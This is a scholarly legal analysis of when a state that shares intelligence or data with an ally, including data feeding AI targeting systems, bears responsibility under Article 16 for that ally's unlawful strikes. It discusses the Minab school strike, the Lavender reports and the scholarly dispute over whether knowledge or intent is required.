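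The agreement's detailed limits protect Americans' privacy. Israel may not use the data to intercept Americans intentionally, must hide their identities in its reports, and must destroy communications to or from US officials. Each year it must report any violations of these rules to the NSA. The agreement has no rule on using the data to choose targets for attack, and the parties declared that it was not legally binding.

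A different restriction once existed. The Intercept's *Israel Hated American Ban on Sharing Intel for Assassinations* (2019) reports that the Israeli unit asked the NSA for the locations of Hezbollah members during Israel's 2006 war with the group. The NSA's liaison officer in Tel Aviv wrote of tense late-night talks about a legal prohibition on providing information "that could be used in targeted killings". The Israeli commander sought an exemption, and the office that oversees US intelligence agencies then settled on a framework for what Israel could receive, the terms of which are still secret. The prohibition came from American law, not Article 16, but it shows that officials saw a close connection between sharing a person's location and killing that person.

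The sharing continued after that. In an April information paper, the NSA (2013) described a dedicated line to Israel for raw material and cooperation on "access, intercept, targeting, language, analysis and reporting". "Targeting" here may well mean choosing whose communications to collect, not whom to attack. The relationship is still a political issue. In November 2026, eleven Democratic senators and Bernie Sanders were pushing to block an expansion of military and intelligence cooperation with Israel, according to i24NEWS's *US senators push to block expanded military and intelligence cooperation with Israel* (2026).

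Australia, the United States and Israel could be States A, B and C in the full chain. Declassified Australia's *Targeting Palestine*, published in the first weeks of the Gaza war that began in October 2023, reported that intelligence from the Pine Gap facility in central Australia went to the NSA and then to the Israeli military. Its main source, David Rosenberg, said that the facility was gathering intelligence "assessed to be useful to Israel". Rosenberg worked there for 18 years but left in 2008, so he had no direct knowledge of its work in 2023. *Targeting Palestine* does not link any specific intelligence from Pine Gap to a particular strike.

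If the chain did run that way, State B's position would be simpler, because it gave data directly to the state that carried out the strike. State A may have aided State C too, because Article 16 does not require the assisting state to provide its help directly. If State B forwards a phone's location unchanged, State A's contribution to the strike is just as large as if it had sent the location to State C itself. If State B's analysts combine the location with other material and send only their own conclusion, the link to State A is weaker, but it may still be enough if the conclusion depended on that location.

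State A's consent to forwarding the data also matters. Consent rules like those in the UKUSA agreement are common, and the Lieber Institute calls the principle behind them the third-party rule. If State A gives permission, it takes a further positive step towards the strike. If State B forwards the data without permission, State A's data still contributes to the strike, but State A probably lacks the knowledge that Article 16 requires.

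The memorandum with Israel is weak evidence of what the allies expected. Israel agrees to apply the same privacy procedures to Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand persons, because the NSA had promised those countries that it would protect their people's information. The NSA evidently thought that the raw data might include these people's communications, but that does not prove that the four governments had collected any of the data or agreed to its transfer. NSA slides from 2007 on the relationship with Israel were marked as releasable to all four governments, though the marking doesn't show that anyone in those countries read them.

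State A might also be responsible for assisting State B. If State B breaches Article 16 by helping State C, that help is itself an internationally wrongful act, and State A may have assisted it by supplying the data. This follows from the text of the rule, but a claimant would have to prove both what State B knew about State C and what State A knew about State B, so this argument is unlikely to be easier to make than the argument that State A assisted State C.

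### Data pooled in a large system

Coalition partners also pool intelligence. Letts, in *Intelligence sharing among coalition forces*, describes a state that contributes to a pool which each partner uses for its own goals. The contributor might object that its data is too diluted to count as assistance and make it responsible, for example if it supplied only one of the 179 data sources used by a system like the Maven installation at Central Command.

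The number of sources in the system does not measure how much State A contributed to a strike. Most of the 179 sources will have no data on a given house, and State A's may be one of only two that have any. Even if State A's feed were decisive for just one target in every hundred, it would be decisive for 130 targets in a campaign against 13,000. State A would not be responsible for all 130 strikes, since many might be lawful, but its small share of the sources would be no defence for the unlawful ones.

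Milanovic rejects a related argument, that a state which supports an ally's war effort in general does not assist the particular crimes within it. Where the ally's violations follow an evident pattern, he considers supporting the war effort and assisting the violations practically inseparable, provided that the support contributed to the violations. He draws on the Bosnian genocide case, in which the International Court of Justice had little doubt that the perpetrators at Srebrenica had acted at least partly with resources from Belgrade's general policy of aid. The court rejected the claim that Serbia was complicit because it did not find that Belgrade had known genocide was coming, not because the aid was too general.

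The objection still holds for some data. If State A's records made no practical difference to a strike, its contribution was trivial and Article 16 does not apply. A pool could contain contributions from twenty states, none significant alone, that together led to an unlawful attack. State B would then be responsible for the attack, but perhaps none of the twenty contributors would be responsible under Article 16.

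More often, though, dilution makes it hard to prove whether State A's data mattered to a strike, even though the question has an answer. Proof may require source tags, search logs and the version of the model that was running that day. State B holds those records, and the victims' families are unlikely to see them. State A may not see them either, unless it asked for access before it joined the pool.

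## Whether the strike itself breaks international law

Even if State A's data was the only lead to a house, State A is not responsible under Article 16 unless State B's strike on that house was wrongful. The number of civilians killed, whether thirty or none, does not by itself determine whether a strike was lawful.

Two bodies of law apply to a strike in war. IHL governs how a state fights and applies to each attack separately. The law on the use of force, which is mostly in the UN Charter, governs whether the state may fight at all. A strike can comply with one and breach the other, so State A's lawyers need to consider both.

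### Lawful strikes and reasonable mistakes

Suppose the phone belongs to a commander of the armed group that State B is fighting. State B's analysts confirm his identity, expect the strike to kill one bystander, and reasonably judge that this would not be excessive. If the war itself is lawful, State B has breached no rule, so State A bears no responsibility for assisting the strike. Using AI to find the commander does not change this, because IHL does not ban AI as such, as JusticeInfo's *AI, international law, and the Minab test* points out.

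AI makes it easier for an officer to be right by luck. If the officer approved the proposal without reading it, State B would still have complied with the rule of distinction, since the target was a fighter. But it may have breached its duty to verify the target, because that duty concerns what attackers do before a strike, regardless of who is killed.

The analysis above applies only in an armed conflict. Outside one, human rights law allows a state to kill only as a last resort against an imminent threat to life. A central objection to the American strikes on suspected drug boats since 2025 is that they don't meet this standard.

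Now suppose that the commander lent his phone to his brother, a teacher, and the strike killed the brother. Lawyers usually ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, takes this approach but adds that attackers must obtain as much relevant information as possible beforehand. Ignorance therefore excuses attackers only if they made a proper effort to find out. If State B watched the house for six hours, an informer placed the commander there, and the brother looked much like him, the mistake was probably reasonable and the strike lawful.

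With AI, what counts as reasonable also depends on what State B knows about its software. Suppose tests showed that the system matched phones to their users correctly 95 per cent of the time in cities but only 60 per cent in villages. A commander who knew this could not reasonably rely on a match in a village without other evidence. No rule of IHL sets a percentage at which a target becomes lawful. Under Additional Protocol I, attackers in doubt must presume that a person is a civilian, and that a house or school is not in military use.

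Woodcock and Dorsey worry that if armed forces come to treat AI-driven speed as normal, errors that once looked careless may start to look reasonable. The risk is real, but courts need not accept this lower standard, because a practice can be careless even if every army follows it.

### Mistakes that feasible checks would have caught

In the third case, State B's database lists the house as the armed group's office. The entry is six years old, a family has since moved in, and nobody at State B looks at a recent image before the strike. State B has breached its duty to do everything feasible to verify the target, even if everyone involved believed the entry was correct.

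What is feasible depends on the time and resources available and the conditions of the operation. A patrol under fire can do much less than a planning staff with a month to prepare. But according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026), a legal analysis of the Minab strike, the duty requires at a minimum that target data be reasonably current.

AI makes some checks easier. Software could compare ten thousand database entries with recent satellite images overnight, which few planning staffs could do by hand. If State B's platform can flag inconsistent intelligence, as Maven now can, State B will struggle to argue that checking for inconsistencies was not feasible.

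AI can also leave less time for each check. If 20 officers work ten hours a day and receive 1,000 proposals a day, they have 12 minutes for each. If the software produces 5,000, they have less than two and a half. State B created this shortage itself, so it is a poor excuse unless the fighting demanded that pace. This is one reason to doubt that human and machine error can be neatly separated. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* observes that AI systems shape how people process intelligence and make decisions.

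### Whether an honest mistake is a breach at all

On the strictest view, the attacker's belief does not matter. *When Intelligence Fails* describes distinction as an objective obligation, under which the target must actually be a military objective and a strike directed at a civilian object is on its face a violation. Victims would not have to prove what the attacker was thinking. But this view would also make the reasonable mistake about the commander's brother unlawful, which is hard to reconcile with the usual practice of judging attackers on the information they had.

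The US military takes a more lenient view. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual, quoted in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* (Kumar, 2026), requires forces to distinguish between targets "in good faith based on the information available to them at the time". Under the manual, mistakes and accidents are not "by themselves" a breach of the duty to take precautions. The argument for this position is that commanders can act only on what they know, and that no army could obey a rule that forbade all error.

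If good faith alone excused a mistake, State B would benefit from checking less, because its officers could more easily be honestly wrong. The American position probably does not excuse every honest mistake. The words "by themselves" leave room for a breach when the mistake resulted from a failure to check, and *When Intelligence Fails* interprets the American rule as requiring a belief that is reasonable as well as sincere. Under that interpretation, the rule differs little from the reasonable commander standard.

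Some lawyers go further and treat certain mistakes as reckless. Woodcock and Dorsey say that relying on data known to be outdated is arguably "reckless disregard towards civilian harm" rather than a genuine accident. Kumar, of Human Rights Watch, argues that such recklessness can be a war crime. She cites the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which held in 2003 that a person who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully. But American military lawyers generally take "wilfully" to mean deliberately. *When Intelligence Fails* also treats recklessness as insufficient under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, which normally requires intent and knowledge.

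This disagreement matters a great deal to the officer who approved the strike, but less to State A, because a careless failure to verify is enough for an internationally wrongful act. In practice, the question is therefore whether the mistake was reasonable, which a record of similar mistakes can help answer. Hathaway and Khan's *"Mistakes" in War* discusses cases such as the American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, which killed ten civilians and was called a "tragic mistake" by the Pentagon. According to Kumar, *"Mistakes" in War* argues that such mistakes often come from predictable failures in the system. If so, a state that keeps making the same error without fixing its cause may be in breach even if each officer acted honestly.

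### Applying the standards to Minab

It is hard to argue that the planners acted reasonably in relying on an outdated database entry for the school in Minab. The school was a fixed building whose civilian use had been visible for years. Boothby points out that the strike came on the first day of the war, after a long military build-up that gave planners every opportunity to choose targets carefully. Kumar adds that the school had a website with photographs of its pupils.

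American forces also knew these checks. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) lists safeguards they had adopted in recent years, including using several intelligence sources and having teams advise on a target's civilian surroundings. The later staff cuts are a poor excuse, because a government should not be able to make a precaution infeasible by dismissing the people who carry it out.

The argument for recklessness depends on what commanders knew. CNN reported, in a story carried by KEYT, that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two of its sources said the commanders did this for "expediency". If the report is correct, the commanders knew they were using old records, though not necessarily that the site in this record was a school. An old record may still be accurate, but a warning about its age is a good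 reason to check it.

It is less clear whether the United States, as a state, knew that the building was a school. The analyst who noticed the change in 2019 and the commanders who never received the note all acted for the United States, yet the ILC Articles have no general rule for combining what different officials know. This gap matters less because of the duty to verify. Kumar notes that the duty to gather information before an attack can extend to the highest levels of command, where officials can do something about a database that corrections cannot reach, even if the officer who approves a strike cannot.

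The planners' best defence is that they had an official record to rely on and a very large number of strikes to prepare. This defence might succeed if good faith were enough. It is much weaker if their belief also had to be reasonable, because the United States chose both the date and the number of targets. Boothby also thinks that Iran clearly breached its own duty to protect civilians by placing a school so close to a base. Such a breach would not release the United States from its obligations.

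*When Intelligence Fails* raises the separate question of whether anyone reassessed the target between missiles. The paper counted three hits, while the UN mission later found two. If the later missiles were already in flight and nobody could redirect them, the relevant decision is the earlier one to fire several at once.

More than 100 international law experts in the United States said in a joint statement on 2 April that the strike likely violated IHL and could be a war crime if those responsible were reckless. The UN mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime.

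The evidence that the strike breached the duty to verify is strong, but whether it was a war crime is more disputed. The strike therefore probably meets the requirement of a wrongful act for holding an ally responsible. If the ally's data contributed to the strike, the next question would be what the ally knew.

### A policy that accepts excessive civilian harm

In the fourth case, State B identifies its target correctly and knows that civilians will probably die, but its policy permits more civilian deaths than the military advantage can justify. Suppose the policy lets officers accept up to 15 civilian deaths to kill any fighter, however junior. A strike expected to kill 15 civilians along with one low-ranking fighter asleep at home would almost certainly breach the rule of proportionality.

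The +972 investigation of Lavender reported that, early in the Gaza war, Israeli officers could accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The Israeli army says it assesses the expected advantage and civilian harm of each strike individually. If the army applied a fixed allowance without that assessment, many strikes could have been unlawful.

Numerical limits on expected civilian deaths are not unlawful in themselves. An army can use one to decide which strikes need a general's approval. The danger is that commanders apply the number instead of making the proportionality judgement the law requires. Ten expected civilian deaths might be proportionate if the strike stops a rocket attack on a city, but excessive if it only kills a courier.

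Software can apply a bad policy, or a bad estimate, to hundreds of strikes. Suppose State B's system estimates how many people are in a house by counting mobile phones. A family of nine may have only four phones, so the system reports four people, and an officer approves the strike because the limit is five. Proportionality depends on the harm that an attacker should expect, and State B should have expected more deaths if it knew that the method missed young children. State A may have contributed to the error if it supplied the phone records behind the estimate.

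### Why an unlawful war widens exposure

The fifth case is a strike in a war that State B had no right to fight. The UN Charter bans force against another state unless the Security Council authorises it or it is a necessary and proportionate act of self-defence against an armed attack. A strike outside these exceptions is wrongful even if it complies with IHL.

Just Security's *Aggression by the United States and Israel, Misdirected Self-Defense by Iran* (2026) argues that the war against Iran fits neither exception, because the Security Council had not authorised it and Iran was neither attacking nor about to attack. The UN mission also said in March that the American and Israeli attacks, and Iran's retaliation across the region, "run counter to the UN Charter", Reuters reported (Le Poidevin, 2026). Neither assessment is legally binding, but an ally sharing data with the United States would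 have to take both seriously.

The article treats the air strikes as parts of a single composite act of aggression, so a state that helps with a strike also helps with the aggression. State A's best defences would otherwise be that its coordinates were correct to the metre, that State B's model made no errors, and that the strike destroyed a missile launcher without harming any civilians. Even if State A proved all of this, the strike would still be unlawful, because State B had no right to use force against that country, and better data and software would only make its unlawful campaign more effective.

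Whether the war itself is lawful can greatly change how many wrongful strikes State A could be responsible for assisting. Suppose State B strikes 13,000 targets and 2 per cent of the strikes breach IHL. If the war is lawful, State A could be responsible for assisting at most 260 wrongful strikes. If the war is unlawful, all 13,000 strikes are wrongful, though State A would be responsible only for those to which it contributed significantly and with the necessary knowledge.

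Some help remains lawful. The article accepts that Britain could intercept Iranian missiles aimed at Gulf states that had taken no part in the war, but argues that it could not let the United States use British bases to strike missile sites inside Iran. By the same reasoning, State A could send launch warnings to help an uninvolved state shoot down missiles, but could not send State B the same data to help it bomb the launchers.

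That distinction depends on the claim that the United States was the aggressor. If it was acting in lawful self-defence, its strikes on the missile sites could be lawful too. A government might also argue that protecting the Gulf states was a separate, defensive operation, even if the wider war was unlawful. According to the article, however, further force was unnecessary because the United States could have ended Iran's attacks on those states by ending its own attack on Iran.

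International humanitarian law applies equally to both armies and protects civilians on both sides, even when the war itself is unlawful. A pilot who bombs a barracks is not a war criminal merely because the war is unlawful. Responsibility for starting the war belongs to the state and, potentially, to the leaders who planned it.

### An obligation that binds both states

Article 16's requirement that the obligation bind both states reflects the principle that a treaty does not bind states outside it. Without this requirement, State B could join a treaty and so limit the help State A may give it, even though State A never agreed to the treaty.

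The requirement is rarely an obstacle when the wrong is an unlawful war, because the Charter's ban on force is also customary law and binds every state. IHL is more complicated because the United States, unlike its Five Eyes partners, is not a party to Additional Protocol I.

Many of the Protocol's rules also bind non-parties as customary law. Boothby considers its rules against attacking civilians and civilian objects binding on the United States, Israel and Iran, none of which is a party. According to Kumar, the United States accepts that the general duty to take precautions is customary law. An American strike that breaches that duty is wrongful under customary law, and the same strike by Britain, which is a party, would also breach the Protocol.

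Customary law does not bind non-parties to every rule in the Protocol. Article 56 specially protects dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, even when they are military objectives, if an attack could release water or radiation and cause severe civilian losses. The United States does not accept this rule as customary law. If the American position is correct and the United States bombs a dam using Australian intelligence, it has not breached this rule, so Australia has not assisted a breach of it. If Australia bombs the dam using American intelligence, Australia breaches the Protocol, but the United States is not responsible for assisting that breach, as in the cluster-bomb example.

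The gap may be smaller in practice than this example suggests, because an attack on a dam that is likely to drown hundreds of civilians would often also breach the proportionality rule, which binds both countries.

### Allies that read the same rule differently

Allies can also accept the same rule but disagree about what it requires. Kumar reports that Australia, France and the Netherlands, among others, read the duty of precaution as requiring accurate intelligence about the area before an attack, including where protected buildings are and how civilians live and move there. The American manual puts more weight on good faith and the information available at the time.

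Suppose Australia gives the United States the location of a warehouse, and American forces strike it without checking who uses it. Australian lawyers might consider the strike unlawful while American lawyers consider it lawful. Article 16 depends on whether the strike was in fact wrongful under the law that bound the United States, not on either government's opinion. An international court with jurisdiction would decide that for itself. Without such a court, Australia would have to act on its own best reading of the law, and American assurances that the strike was legal would not protect Australia if they were wrong.

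Whether the strike was wrongful also depends on whether Australia's stricter reading comes from customary law or only from the Protocol. If customary law requires that much checking, the United States breached it and Australia may have assisted the breach. If only the Protocol does, the American strike was not wrongful on that ground, even though Australia could not lawfully have carried it out. The two duties are worded so similarly that it would often be hard to tell whether customary law requires as much as the Protocol.

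The two readings may be converging. A 2023 amendment to the American manual recognised a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. This duty is close to the Protocol's presumption in cases of doubt, though it leaves open how hard an attacker must look for that information.

State A's policy may require an analyst to read the original intelligence behind every AI proposal, while State B's lets officers rely on a summary. According to *When Intelligence Fails*, American targeting doctrine exceeds what international law requires in some respects. A strike that breaks State B's own manual, or falls short of State A's, is therefore not necessarily an internationally wrongful act. The legal test is whether the officer who read only the summary did everything feasible to verify the target.

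## What the contributing state must know or intend

Suppose State B's strike on the house was unlawful and the phone location from State A contributed significantly to it. State A is responsible under Article 16 only if it had the required state of mind when it sent the location, and lawyers disagree about what is required. The disagreement matters because allies seldom want their partners to break the law but often suspect that they might.

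### The text and the commentary

The text of Article 16 requires only "knowledge of the circumstances" of the wrongful act. The commission's commentary, however, says that the state must help "with a view to facilitating" the act, and that it is not responsible unless the relevant organ "intended, by the aid or assistance given, to facilitate" the wrongful conduct. A state that knows what its partner will do and does not care would therefore meet the requirement in the text, but seemingly not the one in the commentary.

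The commentary is not consistent either. Milanovic counts three uses of "with a view to", three of "deliberately" and two of "intended", alongside references to a state that helps "voluntarily" or "knowingly". The commission never defined intent, and he thinks its members probably each understood the word as their own legal systems do. The commentary on Article 41 adds to the confusion. That article forbids states from helping to maintain a situation created by a serious breach of a peremptory norm, a rule from which no state may depart, such as the ban on genocide. The commission explained that Article 41 does not mention knowledge because a state would hardly lack "notice" of such a breach. It did not mention intent there, as if Article 16 required only knowledge.

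Lawyers who favour the text point out that the commission's members debate the articles more closely than the commentary. The jurist Giorgio Gaja argues that the text should prevail unless the members discussed the discrepancy between the two in a full session, which they did not do for Article 16. Crawford, by contrast, regarded the Articles as evidence of the law and read them together with the commentary. As Moynihan notes, the commission also referred to intent in its 2011 commentary on international organisations, so the word is unlikely to have been a slip.

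### Knowing about the strike and knowing about the data

Knowing that State B will carry out an unlawful strike is different from knowing that it will use the phone location to do so, and State A may be sure of one and unsure of the other. Milanovic criticises the commission for confusing the two. If State B has announced that it will bomb the house however many civilians it kills, but already has a drone overhead, State A may be sure that the strike will be unlawful but doubt that State B will use the phone location. If State B has no other way to find the house but might wait until the family leaves, State A may be unsure whether the strike will be unlawful.

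British officials seem to have been more certain that the American strikes on suspected drug boats were unlawful than that British intelligence would contribute to them. According to a CNN report carried by the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian, they believed that the strikes violated international law and grew concerned that the United States might use British intelligence to select targets.

Before a strike, both questions are about the future, and State B can always change its mind, so knowledge here means foresight. Milanovic argues that the standard must be practical certainty, because nobody can be absolutely certain what another state will do, and a rule requiring absolute certainty could never apply to a future strike.

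State A's intent in helping is direct if it sends the location in order to help the unlawful strike happen, and indirect if it has some other aim but is practically certain that its help will contribute to such a strike. In either case, it need not share State B's reasons for attacking.

### Eight combinations of knowledge and purpose

Milanovic works through eight combinations, using the example of a state that supplies intelligence to a partner that tortures a prisoner. The table applies them to a strike. State B is considering bombing a junior fighter's home at night, which would kill far more civilians than the military advantage could justify. In every row, State B carries out the strike, and the location State A supplied contributes significantly to it.

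| | Did State A expect the unlawful strike? | Did it expect State B to use its location? | Was its purpose to help the strike? | Responsible, on Milanovic's view? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Practically certain | Practically certain | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Practically certain | Thought it possible | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Thought it possible | Practically certain, if the strike happened | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Thought it possible | Thought it possible | Yes | Yes |
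| 5 | Practically certain | Practically certain | No | Yes |
| 6 | Thought it possible | Practically certain, if the strike happened | No | Only if wilfully blind |
| 7 | Practically certain | Thought it possible | No | Only if wilfully blind |
| 8 | Thought it possible | Thought it possible | No | No |

Article 16 covers only row 1 if it requires both certainty and purpose, but it covers rows 1 and 5 if knowledge is enough. The long dispute over whether it requires knowledge or intent is therefore mostly about row 5, where State A knows exactly what will happen, does not want it, and sends the location anyway.

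Rows 2 to 4 depend on Milanovic's argument that purpose can make up for missing knowledge. He compares State A to an untrained shooter who fires at someone from a great distance, expecting to miss, and kills him. The shooter is a murderer because he meant to kill, even though he was unlikely to succeed. Similarly, if an internal memo showed that State A sent the location to help State B bomb the family at night, it should not matter that State A doubted State B would do it. The argument is morally persuasive but hard to reconcile with the text, which expressly requires knowledge. Moynihan requires both knowledge and intent, so her reading seems to exclude these three rows. The difference is likely to affect few cases, since states rarely set out to help their allies commit unlawful acts.

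### The case that knowledge is enough

Vaughan Lowe holds that knowledge is enough, as do Miles Jackson and Vladyslav Lanovoy, who have each written a book on complicity in international law. Their main argument is that a state that sells weapons to a government it knows will use them for war crimes should be held responsible even if it only wanted the money. By the same reasoning, State A should be held responsible even if it only wanted to keep a valuable alliance.

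Those who argue that knowledge is enough also draw on criminal law. Under customary international criminal law, a person who knowingly helps to commit a crime can be guilty of aiding it. It would be odd if an intelligence officer could go to prison for sending a target's location while the officer's state bore no responsibility, especially as criminal law usually has the stricter requirements.

Helmut Aust, who also wrote a book on complicity, rejects the comparison with criminal law. Criminal law protects a narrow set of important interests, while Article 16 applies to every international obligation, including those in trade treaties, so the two may need different standards. Standards within criminal law also vary. The Rome Statute requires someone who aids a crime to act "for the purpose of facilitating" it. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia briefly required the help itself to be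 specifically directed at the crime, then abandoned that test.

The main policy objection to a knowledge test is that it could discourage useful cooperation. Suppose State A learns that a bomber is about to attack a market in State B, and is practically certain that State B's forces will respond by shelling the bomber's whole street. Under a knowledge test, State A might have to withhold the warning or give it in a way that would not help the shelling. Supporters of the test can reply that such cases are rare and that the people on that street matter too. The word "knowledge" also leaves open how sure a state must be. Horvath and Mackenzie-Gray Scott report that experts at the Nottingham workshop who agreed that knowledge was the right test still disagreed about the level of knowledge it required.

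### The case for requiring intent

Crawford and Aust both read the text of Article 16 with its commentary and conclude that the article requires intent. They add that governments would not realistically accept a stricter rule. States often help partners with poor records, especially against terrorism, and supporters of an intent requirement take this as evidence that customary law does not forbid such help. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because custom also depends on what states accept as law, and a government that helps such a partner in secret has not claimed a right to do so.

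During the drafting, the United States asked the commission to make the intent requirement clear and to construe it narrowly. The Netherlands proposed a much broader rule, under which a state would be responsible if it "knows or should have known" the circumstances, but the commission did not adopt it. Other states argued for a stricter test. Moynihan reads the governments' statements from those years as leaning towards requiring intent, but Milanovic points out that the overwhelming majority of states have said nothing about the scope of the requirement.

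If intent means purpose, the rule would cover very few cases. State A usually wants to help kill the fighter, not the family in the next room. Whether it "intended" to help the unlawful strike would then depend on how the strike is described, and State A's lawyers would choose a description that omits the family. Critics also say that purpose is too hard to prove, because a sensible official would not put an unlawful purpose in writing.

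Milanovic thinks this last difficulty is exaggerated, because courts regularly infer purpose from conduct. In 2018 the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had restricted the rights of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in order to suppress political pluralism. It did not need to identify the officials who had that purpose. But purpose would be harder to infer in cases of intelligence sharing, because most of the conduct is secret.

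### When near-certainty counts as intent

Moynihan and Milanovic both resolve most of the dispute by treating near-certainty as a form of intent. In Milanovic's example, a man blows up a train to kill one passenger, knowing that the others will die too. The law in many countries treats him as having intended the other deaths, even though he does not want them. State A is in much the same position if it is practically certain that State B will destroy the whole house and that the location it shared will help, even if it wanted only the fighter dead.

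Moynihan also relies on the Rome Statute's general definition of intent, under which a person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or "is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". An example from the commission's work supports this reading. In 1978 Roberto Ago, the official then in charge of the project, cited West Germany's provision of airbases to American aircraft bound for Lebanon in 1958 as a case of assistance. A scholar whom Moynihan cites thinks Germany was practically certain how the United States would use the bases, but the example does not require Germany to have wanted that use.

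The older camps are also closer to this position than their labels suggest. Crawford and Jackson both accept that intent can be imputed to a state that has near-certain knowledge. Aust, writing with Georg Nolte, allowed that sufficient knowledge can sometimes make up for a lack of intent. Most leading writers would therefore probably hold State A responsible in row 5, whether they called its state of mind knowledge or intent.

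One objection to this solution is that "with a view to" most naturally means purpose, so the solution stretches the commentary's wording. The Rome Statute is also an awkward model, because its general definition of intent includes near-certainty but its rule on aiding a crime refers to purpose. Milanovic acknowledges that he is arguing for how lawyers should understand Article 16, and that there is too little state practice to show that customary law already has this content.

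Near-certainty also has no precise threshold. Milanovic asks whether someone who would call 95 per cent certainty knowledge would say the same of 90 or 75. American intelligence analysts use a standard scale on which "almost certain" means 95 to 99 per cent, "very likely" 80 to 95, and "likely" 55 to 80. Milanovic sees little practical difference between the top two bands, and a court might well infer practical certainty if State A's analysts had written that an unlawful strike was "very likely". It should be much more reluctant to do so if they had written "likely", which can mean little better than even odds.

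Neither author treats a consciously accepted risk as enough, although some civil-law countries count it as a form of intent. Milanovic's reason is that Article 16 is broad. If accepting a risk were enough, a state that shared information despite some risk of misuse could be responsible for assisting a breach of an investment treaty. He prefers to leave liability for risk to the more specific rules of IHL and human rights law, which can be stricter.

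### Wilful blindness

A rule that depends on knowledge gives officials a reason not to find things out. To prevent this, Moynihan, Jackson and Milanovic would extend Article 16 to wilful blindness, which means suspecting a fact and deliberately not checking it. Lowe doubts that a tribunal would let a state avoid responsibility by declining to inquire despite clear indications.

Wilful blindness comes from English criminal law, where it describes someone who suspects the truth but does not confirm it "because he wanted in the event to be able to deny knowledge". American courts also adopted the idea. In 1994 the US Justice Department discussed it in an opinion on American help to countries that shoot down civil aircraft suspected of drug trafficking, a problem similar to sharing targeting data.

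Lawyers use the term for three different things, as Milanovic explains:

- A court may infer from the evidence that a state actually knew. He accepts this but thinks it needs no special name, because courts draw such inferences all the time.
- A court may hold a state responsible because it ought to have asked more questions. He rejects this for Article 16, since it replaces knowledge with negligence.
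- A court may find that officials deliberately avoided information that would have made them practically certain. He considers this defensible, because someone who arranges not to know is as much to blame as someone who knows.

Suppose State B offers State A its damage reports, and State A's officials decline them to avoid reading about dead civilians. If the reports would have shown that State B was bombing family homes as a matter of policy and using locations supplied by State A to do it, State A was wilfully blind. If the reports were too vague to settle either point, the case would not meet Milanovic's test, because reading them would not have made State A practically certain. He applies this test to rows 6 and 7 of the table, though it could logically extend to row 8 if State A had avoided the truth on both points.

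Moynihan's version seems somewhat easier to satisfy. She finds no general duty to enquire under Article 16, but says that a state that fails to enquire despite credible evidence of illegality may be held to have turned a blind eye. Court judgments, reports by fact-finding commissions and accounts from independent monitors on the ground can be credible evidence. A disputed newspaper story might not be, and publication does not prove that the relevant officials saw the information.

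Public statements can make it harder for a state to plead ignorance, as the boat strikes show. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, publicly called the strikes "extrajudicial killing". Opinio Juris' *On Notice* (2026) argues that states which provided intelligence for the strikes may be responsible for their part in them. A government that kept supplying boat locations after such warnings could still dispute the law or deny that its data contributed, but it could hardly claim to have been unaware that the killings might be unlawful.

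The doctrine's weakness is that it comes from one legal tradition and appears in neither the text of Article 16 nor the commentary. It can also become a general duty to investigate, which the commission did not adopt. A group of scholars led by André Nollkaemper has nevertheless proposed holding a state responsible if it should have known the circumstances. Their test would be simpler for victims to use. But Milanovic points out that even a thorough investigation may leave a state honestly uncertain about what its partner will do, so a duty to investigate would not remove the problem of risk.

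### What the Bosnian Genocide judgment decided

The International Court of Justice came closest to settling the dispute in its 2007 Bosnian Genocide judgment, where it recognised Article 16 as customary law. The article did not apply directly to Serbia's support for the Bosnian Serb forces that carried out the Srebrenica massacre of July 1995, because those forces were not a state, so the Court used it by analogy to interpret the Genocide Convention's ban on complicity.

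Genocide requires a specific intent to destroy a group. The court said that a person who gave help could not be complicit unless they "at the least" acted knowingly, which included being aware of that intent. The claim against Serbia failed on this requirement because the perpetrators had decided on genocide only shortly beforehand, and the court did not find that Belgrade had been "clearly aware" of the decision.

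Those who think complicity requires intent and those who think knowledge is enough can both cite the judgment. Crawford took the words "at the least" as a hint that complicity requires intent as well as knowledge, but Jackson does not accept that reading. The court did not need to decide whether intent is required, because knowledge was missing. The judgment counts against a "should have known" standard for complicity, since it treats actual knowledge as the minimum.

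Serbia's position was close to row 6. It knew of a serious risk of genocide, and Milanovic reads the judgment as accepting that Serbia's aid was so extensive that it would inevitably assist a genocide if one took place. The court still required more to find complicity, but it held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent the genocide. That is a separate duty, which arises once a state is aware, or should normally have been aware, of a serious risk. Milanovic suspects that this alternative made it easier for the judges to reject complicity, and that a court might be less strict where no such duty existed.

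### How much detail the state must know

State A does not have to know which house State B will hit or on which night. Milanovic cites a judgment of the Yugoslavia tribunal under which even a criminal accomplice need not foresee the place, time or number of the crimes, as long as the accomplice knows their general type and nature. He sees no reason to demand more from a state. If State A knows that State B routinely bombs the homes of junior fighters at night with their families inside, it knows the kind of wrong its location data will help State B commit.

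Moynihan writes that the assisting state must know of "specific illegality", which sounds stricter, but her example suggests that the two positions are compatible. A state that supplies weapons must know more than that its partner is at war. It must know, for instance, that the partner will use the weapons in deliberately indiscriminate attacks. This requires knowing what kind of wrong the partner will commit, but not when or where. Lowe adds that a state is not responsible if its partner could have achieved the same objective lawfully but unexpectedly chose an unlawful way.

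The knowledge requirement is harder to apply to large data feeds. Suppose State A sends State B 200 phone locations, each with a 2 per cent chance of leading to an unlawful strike. For any one location, State A is far from certain that an unlawful strike will follow. But if the chances are independent, the probability that at least one location leads to an unlawful strike is about 98 per cent. State A could therefore be practically certain that its feed will contribute to an unlawful strike without knowing which location will lead to one.

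If knowing that some strikes will probably be unlawful were enough, Article 16 would reach almost any ally that shares a great deal of data during a war, since every large campaign is likely to include some unlawful strikes. A sensible line would separate a known policy or pattern from the occasional failures of a force that generally tries to obey the law. The argument for responsibility is stronger if those failures share a cause that the contributing state knows about, such as a rule that lets officers skip a required check. No court has yet decided where the line falls.

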